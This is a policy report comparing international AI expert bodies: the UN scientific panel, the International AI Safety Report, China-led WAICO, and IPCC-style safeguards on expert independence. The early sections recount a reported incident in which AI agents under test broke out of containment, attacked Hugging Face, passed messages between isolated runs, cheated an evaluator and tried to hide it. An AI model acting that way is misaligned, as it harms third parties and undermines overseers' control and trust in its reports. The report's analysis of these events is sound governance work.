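The panel's next publication dealt with a single cyberattack. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software when they hacked the systems around the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited.

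The panel published its brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. It could work this fast partly because both companies and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already investigated and published accounts. The brief is an advance unedited version, which the panel plans to update.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* covers events between May and July 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, all without a human directing the individual steps.

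The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, gives two lessons. The immediate one is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried by evidence that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Researchers call a mismatch between a system's goals and its developers' intentions misalignment. Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together in a real system.

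The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, since stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. It described how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers, for instance through incident reports and several layers of safeguards, but it made no recommendations and left the choice to governments.

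The press release is less restrained and asserts that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one company's failure, even with the wider research the panel cites. Busy officials are more likely to read the release than the brief.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed to commission the other assessment at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Bengio chairs this one as well. More than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers have the final say. Outside reviewers have included staff of civil society groups and of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 2026 edition describes ways of managing risks but does not endorse any policy.

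| | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | UN General Assembly | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit |
| Who writes it | 40 members, with UN staff in support | A chair and more than 100 experts |
| What governments do | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
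| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The two assessments are less independent than this comparison suggests. Bengio is involved in both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its claims, including that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Both also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence may be too late to act on it. A government should therefore not count agreement between the two assessments as two separate confirmations. A second assessment would be a better check on the first if different people led it.

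At least one concern raised in the International AI Safety Report has been borne out. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a public discussion of the report on 20 February 2026. Asked what had changed since the previous edition, Bengio pointed to agents that can work for long periods, use login credentials, reach the internet and interact with one another. OpenAI's agents began to misbehave in roughly this way in May. But the warning was general, and no company was required to respond to it.

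### Do the reports hide who is responsible?

Some critics think that the UN panel's neutral language protects AI companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces how official definitions of AI have changed. In 2019 the OECD defined AI as a system that people design to operate with some autonomy and that works towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision removed the mentions of design and of human-defined objectives, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the mention of design. The UN panel's definition refers to machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or anyone's objectives. Salvaggio argues that governments will copy this definition and then write policies that overlook the people who build AI.

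Salvaggio's criticism applies more to the panel's definition of AI than to the rest of its report. Salvaggio acknowledges one passage in which the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. Elsewhere the panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. A law also does not have to assign responsibility through its definition of AI. The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers", a term it defines separately, and the Example Treaty could do the same with "developers". Salvaggio's worry is more serious for governments that borrow the definition without writing such duties.

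Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar complaint about the September brief. They argue that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do, and that a system will take harmful shortcuts if developers give it a fixed goal, block the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules. They prefer ordinary corporate liability to a search for technical remedies. They also object to language that suggests the agents have minds, such as the brief's statement that agents "willingly" risked losing their reward for the benefit of the group.

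The panel had anticipated some of this. It explains in a note in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues quote the note but think the panel ignored it in the rest of the text. The brief also discusses liability, but mostly lists the difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm and dealing with losses too large for one firm to pay.

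OpenAI has come round to a view close to the panel's. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This evidence comes from the people who know the systems best, but they also have the most to lose from an investigation. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk giving the company a defence.

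Misaligned agents and careless managers could both have contributed to the breach. The two sides disagree about whether good security would be enough to prevent another. If Tucker and colleagues are right, a developer can avoid a repeat by containing its tests better and setting better rules for its agents, and the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to do so. If the panel is right about training, more capable agents will escape better containment, and a treaty would have to cover how companies train models as well as how they contain them. One incident in a badly secured environment cannot settle this, but tests of similar agents under strong security would be more informative.

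### Credibility with scientists, legitimacy with governments

Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns instead that governments may ignore a panel that has nothing to do with them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that a scientific body needs both credibility and political legitimacy, and that gaining one can mean losing the other. Pouget and colleagues had described much the same trade-off.

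The UN AI panel leans towards credibility. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two groups still disagreed when the General Assembly adopted the resolution. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for developing countries and China, stressed their full inclusion in AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the panel's scientific independence.

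Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a resolution that does not specify how the panel should adopt procedures, settle disagreements or check drafts. At the vote in February 2026, the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on such procedures and publish them. Oweke adds that the thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, which matters because the panel's most contested work so far is its brief on Hugging Face.

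The panel's defenders can point out that developing countries got much of what they wanted in the July report. Large parts of it cover the gap between rich and poor countries in computing power, skills and influence. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, China asked it to make building countries' capacity a core issue, and the report gives the subject a prominent place. The panel did this without government control over its text.

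The panel's independence from industry is harder to defend. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an early design for the panel, had recommended a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's secretariat names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. An article at Tech Policy Press objects that the secretariat does not publish the amounts, and that naming donors does not in itself manage their influence.

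The same article raises the question of whether governments can filter what the panel writes. The panel has since addressed this in the press release for the September brief, which says that its findings do not need UN review or approval. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN University employs three people who help with drafting, but they report to the panel on content.

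Oweke says that governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies that work on AI, partly because those agencies compete for money and influence. As a compromise, the head of the digital office coordinates the secretariat, and other bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, supply most of the note-takers.

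### What governments have done with the reports

The UN panel's work is supposed to reach governments through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that the same resolution created. Companies, researchers and campaigners can also attend. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Delegates had less than a week to read the panel's report beforehand. The resolution called only for a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement.

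Guterres gave the clearest response to the July report, drawing the political conclusions that the panel could not. UN News (2026) quotes him as saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait." Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him urging leaders to use the evidence to "act together, and without delay". His November call for a global framework went further, but governments have no duty to follow it.

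The September brief appeared as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. A photograph in Tucker and colleagues' article shows Bengio at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security two days later. Nguyen and colleagues report that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, including those of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, have opened inquiries into the Hugging Face breach. Both companies had disclosed the breach two months before the brief came out, so these officials did not need the UN panel to alert them.

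None of these responses is a law, treaty provision or regulator's decision based on a finding of either assessment. The UN panel's oldest report is five months old, so it is too early to expect its work to have led to one. The International AI Safety Report has had longer, but it has no formal link to any body that makes rules, so an official who agreed with it would still have to find another process in which to use it.

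The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will have a better opportunity in 2027. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May. The Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, which will contribute to the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments can also decide the panel's future in that review.

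## Is the new World AI Cooperation Organization such an expert body?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would help governments cooperate on spreading and using AI. Its role differs from that of the global expert body that people imagine as a "World AI Organization", despite the similar name. WAICO's founding agreement does not include a scientific organ, although the members could add one later.

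### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang of China announced the plan on 26 July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which wanted to close the gap between countries with advanced technology and those without it. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

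More states joined within weeks. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, which follows Chinese policy for European standards organisations, lists 37 members by early August. Sixteen, including Russia, are listed under Asia, thirteen under Africa, five under Latin America and the Caribbean, and three under Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the larger members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and all European Union member states are not on the list.

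China is the only WAICO signatory with companies near the front of the field. This would hamper any expert work at WAICO, because no member government could order OpenAI or Google to open their records. Under the Example Treaty, a large share of the training runs above 10^26 operations would take place in a country that has not joined WAICO.

The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that there were 38 founding members by then and that China was the first of them to approve. No report of a second ratification had appeared by early December, so the agreement is probably not yet in force.

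### What the agreement provides for

Magliveras, who analysed the agreement article by article, lists four purposes and six functions. One purpose is to deal jointly with the risks of AI, but none of the functions is to assess them. WAICO would match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help countries train people, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It would also encourage open-source software and work with other international organisations. Like the UN AI panel, it would cover only civilian AI.

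The agreement creates a Council, in which the member states take decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council's yearly plenary session elects a chairperson, taking geographical balance into account. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. In August, SESEC reported that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership. Magliveras mentions no rule on how the Secretariat hires its staff or protects them from government instructions.

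Decisions need a quorum of two-thirds of the members. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision if all 29 original signatories were members. It would take 14 if all 20 members of a minimum quorum voted, and fewer if some abstained. With only three members, two would make a quorum and could decide for the whole organisation. Magliveras warns that WAICO might then amount to a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of founding an international organisation.

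Members pay yearly contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The scale sorts countries into ten classes and has an extra one for the least developed. WAICO may also take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and may earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes or restrict its work.

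WAICO would have little power over its members. They must pay contributions but can leave with a year's notice. Magliveras thinks the organisation could one day issue binding principles on AI without a further treaty, but describes no article that lets it inspect a member's data centres or punish a member for breaking a rule.

### Could it report impartially?

An impartial expert body needs members whom governments cannot easily choose for their opinions. WAICO has no appointed experts yet. If the Council created a scientific committee, the member governments would choose its members unless they gave that power to someone else. They could presumably also vote to close the committee if they disliked its work.

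The funding rules would allow an AI company to help pay for a body that assessed its products. The ban on gifts that distort WAICO's purposes is a weak safeguard, because one of those purposes is to make AI more widely accessible. A company that wants to sell more AI has the same aim, so the Council could accept its money in good faith.

Matching suppliers with customers creates a similar difficulty. If WAICO's staff introduced a Chinese developer to an African health ministry, and evidence later emerged that the developer's model was unsafe, WAICO would have to publicise the failure of a deal it had arranged. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long both promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checked for misuse. But its inspectors work under a detailed legal system of safeguards, and WAICO has no comparable system.

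Magliveras does not mention any right for WAICO's staff or advisers to publish findings on their own authority. Since the Secretariat's job is to carry out the Council's decisions, a critical report would probably need governments' approval, whereas the UN AI panel can publish without it.

The hardest test would be a finding that a leading Chinese model was dangerous. China would have no veto. If all 38 founding members joined and voted, 26 votes would be enough to publish the finding and 13 would be enough to block it. But many of those states might depend on China for training, technology or money. China might well accept such a finding, but if it did not, none of the rules Magliveras describes would protect the experts.

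WAICO therefore does not meet the definition of an expert body. Its founders set it up for a different purpose, cooperation and development.

### Where one study places WAICO

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with fourteen other international arrangements on AI, ranging from the EU's AI Act to the African Union's AI strategy. They coded who may join each one and how much organisation it has. The organisation score runs from 0 to 5, with points for a published charter, permanent staff, a separate budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

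They also scored what each arrangement emphasises, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of several principles, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive result means a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative result means it leans towards rights and safety. Here are eight of the fifteen cases.

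| Arrangement | Who may join | Orientation | Organisation (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | States in the region | +1.5 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN AI panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share certain values | −1.0 | 4 |
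| Council of Europe convention | States that share certain values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that WAICO combined three features that no existing multilateral body combined: it was open to any state, it set no test of political values, and it put development first. Only China's 2023 initiative held a similar position, and that was a declaration with no organisation behind it. They concluded that the International Telecommunication Union did not fill the gap, even though any state can join it and it works on the digital divide, because it is a technical agency within the UN and not a general body for governing AI.

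The gap is narrower than it looks. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state and stresses development as much as WAICO does, but it falls half a point outside WAICO's corner of the map. Guey and colleagues justify this by its grounding in human rights, which is a fair but subtle distinction. The index also has three principles on the positive side and only two on the negative, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1.0 even though it favoured neither side.

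Guey and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Independent coders might score the texts differently, and nobody has formally tested this. The fifteen cases are a selection from more than a hundred institutions. The researchers coded WAICO from its founders' statements of intent, while several of the other institutions had negotiated legal texts, and early declarations tend to promise more. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they declare no competing interests and have published their data for others to check.

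The signing has already made WAICO's score for organisation out of date. WAICO received one point, the same as the 2023 initiative and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies. It now has a charter, voting rules, a defined membership and provision for a secretariat, so it would probably score at least four on the same scale. WAICO could earn those points before opening an office, so the scale is a poor measure of whether an organisation works.

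Their predictions have fared better. They correctly predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and that the agreement would impose no political condition on joining. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which is broadly true, although Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. None of their measures covers scientific independence, so even a perfect score would not show that WAICO is a credible source of findings about dangerous models.

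### What defenders and critics dispute

WAICO's defenders point to a real gap in Western-led arrangements. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight they studied put development at the centre, and six gave it no weight. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by CISS, an institute at Tsinghua University, credits WAICO with giving the Global South more representation and a stronger voice. The voting rules support this claim, because Lesotho's vote counts as much as China's.

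President Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If only the other 37 founding members shared them, each would get about 27 places a year. That could help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not by itself let a country build or test advanced models.

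Critics fear that poorer states will gain a vote in WAICO but lose their independence in practice. SESEC compares WAICO with China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. A contributor to a discussion by CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, argues that China built WAICO to make its alternative to rights-based AI governance seem normal, and that Serbia has given it early legitimacy. Another contributor thinks it may be wrong to see WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body.

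Neither side has much evidence yet, since WAICO has not adopted a standard. Members with few engineers would find it hard to challenge a draft by Chinese specialists, whatever the voting rules. But the same states have little influence over standards that American and European specialists write, and in WAICO they would at least have a vote.

WAICO's relationship to the UN is less clear. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. Yet one of WAICO's functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, and SESEC lists support for the UN among WAICO's three priorities. Magliveras, who harshly criticises the UN's record, argues that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI and that newcomers will naturally try to take over its role.

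Guey and colleagues think that WAICO could compete with the UN for the loyalty of developing countries, but that it is more likely to coordinate their positions. All 37 states on SESEC's list also belong to the UN, so they could agree on a position at WAICO in Shanghai and then argue for it at the UN in New York. That would be ordinary bloc politics, much like what European governments do through the EU.

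Critics have a stronger case when they say the organisation has little substance. The CEIAS contributor who worries about Serbia also calls China's bid for leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Some supporters want far more than the agreement provides. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published eight days after the signing, the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a WAICO with standing committees of AI safety specialists, a facility for evaluating the most capable models, and an advisory council in which affected communities, developers and governments have an equal voice. Members would begin with a framework convention and add binding duties in later protocols.

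The Council could create part of this design under its existing power to set up subsidiary bodies. A scientific committee might be useful to members that lack their own specialists, particularly if it included researchers from states outside WAICO. Without those researchers, its findings would have little influence on US policymakers.

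## How could the experts be chosen and kept independent?

Any expert body on AI could lose its independence in three ways. Governments could put pressure on the experts, AI companies could give them a financial stake in its conclusions, and the experts could share mistaken beliefs because they come from a small research community. A rule against one of these may do nothing about the others, since researchers who own no shares in AI companies and hold no government job can still all make the same mistake.

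The climate panel's conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. People have a conflict if a report's conclusions could bring them a direct and material gain. Someone who holds a strong view but does not stand to gain from it has a bias. The IPCC tries to remove conflicts, but it only balances biases, by putting people with different views on the same team.

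| Threat | How it could work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from governments | A state nominates loyal candidates, threatens the budget or deletes a finding | Selection by someone other than the nominating states; fixed terms; limited grounds for removal; funding agreed years ahead; dissent in footnotes instead of deletions |
| Money from industry | An expert owns shares in a developer or is applying for a job there | Disclosure; sale of shares; recusal, which means standing aside from a decision; waiting periods between jobs |
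| Shared beliefs | Experts all overlook a risk, or all exaggerate it | Members with different training and views; outside reviewers; published comments and dissent |

### Who chooses the IPCC's authors

The IPCC's member states elect a Bureau of experts to direct its work. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member states then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. In the United Kingdom, an official in the energy ministry makes the nominations, according to the government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025).

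The Bureau members responsible for each volume choose its authors. They may pick people who were not nominated but whose publications they know. They must look for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and sexes, and a mix of new and experienced authors. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), teams may include experts from industry and non-profit organisations.

Governments influence the pool of candidates more than the final choice. In August 2025 the IPCC announced that it had appointed 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, or about 18%, for its seventh assessment. At that rate, no government could count on getting a particular candidate appointed. Observer organisations can also nominate experts, so a scientist whose own government dislikes them could still be chosen.

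### From first draft to approved summary

IPCC authors write a first draft, in which they must identify rival views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts then review it, normally for eight weeks. After the authors revise the draft, governments and experts review it for at least another eight weeks. Each chapter normally has two to four Review Editors, who help the authors take account of the comments and may not be authors or reviewers of the same material. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

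Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole but "approve" the summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting open to all member states. They consult the lead authors to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. The procedures set aside five to seven working days for the synthesis report, which combines the separate volumes and has a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50 pages.

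This protects the science better than the phrase "government approval" suggests, because governments cannot easily rewrite hundreds of pages of chapters. But after governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may still change them to match the summary, so wording that diplomats negotiated can end up in the chapters. The authors must list such changes in writing.

The two review rounds alone normally take sixteen weeks, longer than the UN AI panel took to write its entire first report. An AI body that had to work faster could still appoint separate Review Editors and publish the comments and replies, because these steps add little time.

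### The 2010 review and the rules that followed

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, more than twenty years after its founding. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) reported that the panel's science had come under greater scrutiny because its 2007 assessment falsely stated that Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035. Critics also objected that the chair, Rajendra Pachauri, advised green energy companies and sat on their boards. Pachauri considered the matter closed because he had given away the board fees.

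In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. According to the council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), it appointed a committee of twelve experts, chaired by the Princeton economist Harold Shapiro, which held public sessions, interviewed people and posted a questionnaire that anyone could answer. Twelve outside experts checked the draft, and two monitors made sure that the committee considered their comments. The IPCC's own backers paid for the review, but the council chose the reviewers. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two sponsors, commissioned the work under a $950,000 contract, and seven governments contributed.

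The InterAcademy Council (2010) concluded that the IPCC's assessment process had been "successful overall" but that the panel needed to fundamentally reform its management. Its proposals included an executive committee that could make decisions on the panel's behalf, according to SCNAT's *Review of the IPCC Assessment Procedure*. The Council also wanted conflict-of-interest rules. According to a background paper by the IPCC (2011), it suggested borrowing features from the US National Research Council, such as distinguishing strong opinions from conflicts of interest and checking whether authors would be reviewing their own work or their employer's.

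The IPCC acted fairly quickly, adopting a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and the procedures and disclosure form in November (IPCC, 2016). At the November session it also made decisions on anonymous expert review and the sessions that approve summaries. An AI body could write such rules before its first scandal.

The IPCC's disclosure form covers jobs, consulting, research funding, patents, board seats and investments, including stock options, but not broadly diversified funds that the person doesn't control. Only current interests count, which would include an application for a job at an oil company but not the possibility of applying one day. People with a conflict can sell the asset that causes it or recuse themselves. If neither works, the IPCC may still admit an author who can make a "unique contribution", as long as it can manage the conflict and publishes its reasons.

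Two features of these rules would be harder to defend in AI. The forms are confidential, so outsiders learn about a conflict only when the IPCC grants an exception. The committee that decides on exceptions is made up of elected members of the IPCC's own Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise from its UN sponsors, but a government that already distrusted the experts would want judges from outside.

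### The Oxford proposal of April 2025

While the UN was designing its AI panel, three scholars linked to the University of Oxford proposed dividing it into three layers so that it could satisfy both scientists and governments (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*).

Morse and colleagues proposed putting a council of 40 states at the top. The General Assembly would elect them for three years, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. The number comes from a UN draft of March 2025, which proposed a committee of 40 individuals. Morse and colleagues gave the seats to states instead because they thought governments would pay more attention to a report they had helped to approve. They pointed to similar councils at the International Civil Aviation Organization (36 states) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (35).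 Members would rotate to give smaller countries a turn, though the leading AI countries would by custom always have a seat.

Morse and colleagues propose that a committee of 15 to 20 experts, sitting below the council, write the yearly report. The UN draft had suggested 20, and they do not explain why they would allow as few as 15. They would bar members from having direct ties to industry or government because the people who write the main report need scientific credibility. The Secretary-General would nominate the experts and the council would approve them.

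Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for sustainable development. Each group could include up to three people with ties to industry, because the panel would need the latest information. Three people would make up 15% to 20% of a group. The proposal doesn't explain why the limit is three, and its detailed text seems to count people with ties to civil society toward the same limit.

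The voting rules are the most original part. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, which means 27 of the 40 states if all of them vote. A state that lost the vote could only add a footnote of dissent, whereas under the IPCC's practice of consensus, a single government can hold up a sentence. The working groups would also publish preliminary drafts before the council saw the final report, so that governments could not suppress a finding unnoticed.

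However, the final report would also need a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block it. The General Assembly did not create a council of states, so the UN AI panel avoids this risk but lacks the political support that Morse and colleagues hoped for.

### Who can remove a member, and who pays them?

Rules about balance and disclosure matter less if somebody can dismiss an inconvenient expert or cut off their income. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines how evaluators of AI systems could avoid this pressure. It compares several existing bodies, including the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by the social media company Meta. The table adds the IPCC, whose authors volunteer their time (IPCC call for authors, 2025).

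| Expert | Who can remove them? | Who pays them? |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC author | The Bureau or the conflict-of-interest committee, over an unresolved conflict | Usually their employer |
| Committee member in the Oxford proposal | No rule on removal, but a term lasts only two years unless renewed | Usually their employer |
| Evaluator whom an AI company invites | The company, by ending access | Often the company |
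| Member of Meta's Oversight Board | A trust, if its trustees consent | The trust, with money from Meta |
| Evaluator in the plan by Kalkar and colleagues | An oversight body, for poor work or lost independence | A fund that companies must pay into |

The Oxford proposal is weakest on removing experts. Its experts could serve again after two years, so those who wanted another term would have a reason not to offend the states that approve appointments. A single, longer term would avoid this. The treaty could also list the grounds for dismissal, such as hiding a shareholding, and let the other experts decide.

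Volunteers save the expert body money but still depend on their employers. That may be harmless for a climate scientist at a public university, but the AI research community as a whole relies on industry. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that the field's leading conference organise scientific consensus for governments, but acknowledges that it depends heavily on industry funding and has industry representatives in its leadership. He believes ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Paying at least the lead authors a salary from the expert body would protect their independence better.

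Meta put $130 million into the trust for its Oversight Board. The company cannot take the money back or dismiss a member directly, but it can decline to add more. Kalkar and colleagues would instead make companies pay fees into a common fund, whose administrators would choose and pay the evaluators. They want to avoid a repeat of the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and switched agencies if they did not get the top rating.

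The Example Treaty could borrow this idea by charging a fee for every training run that needs review. But the experts' income would then fall if their findings led governments to ban large runs. Contributions from the parties, fixed for several years at a time, would avoid this problem, although a large state could still refuse to pay.

### When the best-informed experts own shares

AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, which people keep after leaving. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many experts on the most capable systems hold shares in the companies that build them. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors, but admitting them without safeguards would create conflicts of interest.

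Under one proposal, the rules on financial stakes depend on a person's role in the audit. A lead auditor should have no direct stake in the company under audit and should disclose any indirect stake, such as an investment in a fund that holds its shares. Anyone else on the audit should disclose any stake they have. The proposal also calls for waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent company employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. Kalkar and colleagues favour a stricter rule, under which people would stand aside if they or a close relative owned shares in the company under evaluation.

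Former employees could sell their shares, but Brundage and colleagues point out that many leading AI companies are private, so a sale at short notice may be impossible. Selling may become easier, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange.

These rules concern audits of one company at a time, and a global expert body would need broader ones. A finding about the danger of large models affects every developer. An expert who owns shares in one laboratory could gain from a report that makes a rival look reckless, even if the report never mentions the laboratory they invested in. The body's disclosure rule should therefore cover shares in any large AI developer, chip maker or cloud company.

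Science academies have long warned against applying conflict-of-interest rules mechanically. IAP, a global network of academies, decided against rigid standards in its own policy because the most competent people often hold several positions, some of which look like conflicts but give a panel insight it needs. That approach works best when people already trust whoever makes the exceptions, and American and Chinese officials may not trust the same person.

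### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Even experts with no conflicts of interest would depend on AI companies for facts. AI developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 on a 2025 index of their openness, cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Six large developers, including OpenAI and Google, got zero for the information they disclosed about their models. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues count this among the most cooperative disclosures so far, yet key sections were still blacked out and outsiders could not reproduce the safety findings.

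Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a test that shows how well a model helps with bioweapons could itself help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure for scientific papers. Authors would publish their evidence if that is safe, and otherwise show it to reviewers in confidence. If they can do neither, they could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. An expert body could adopt the same rule, so that it would never tell the parties to the Example Treaty that a model was safe based only on its developer's word.

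Brundage and colleagues describe ways to show auditors secret material, such as letting a few of them read it on company premises under a confidentiality agreement. They rank audits on four levels of assurance. Today's best audits reach the first level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, then, an expert body would have to accept some risk that a company was misleading it.

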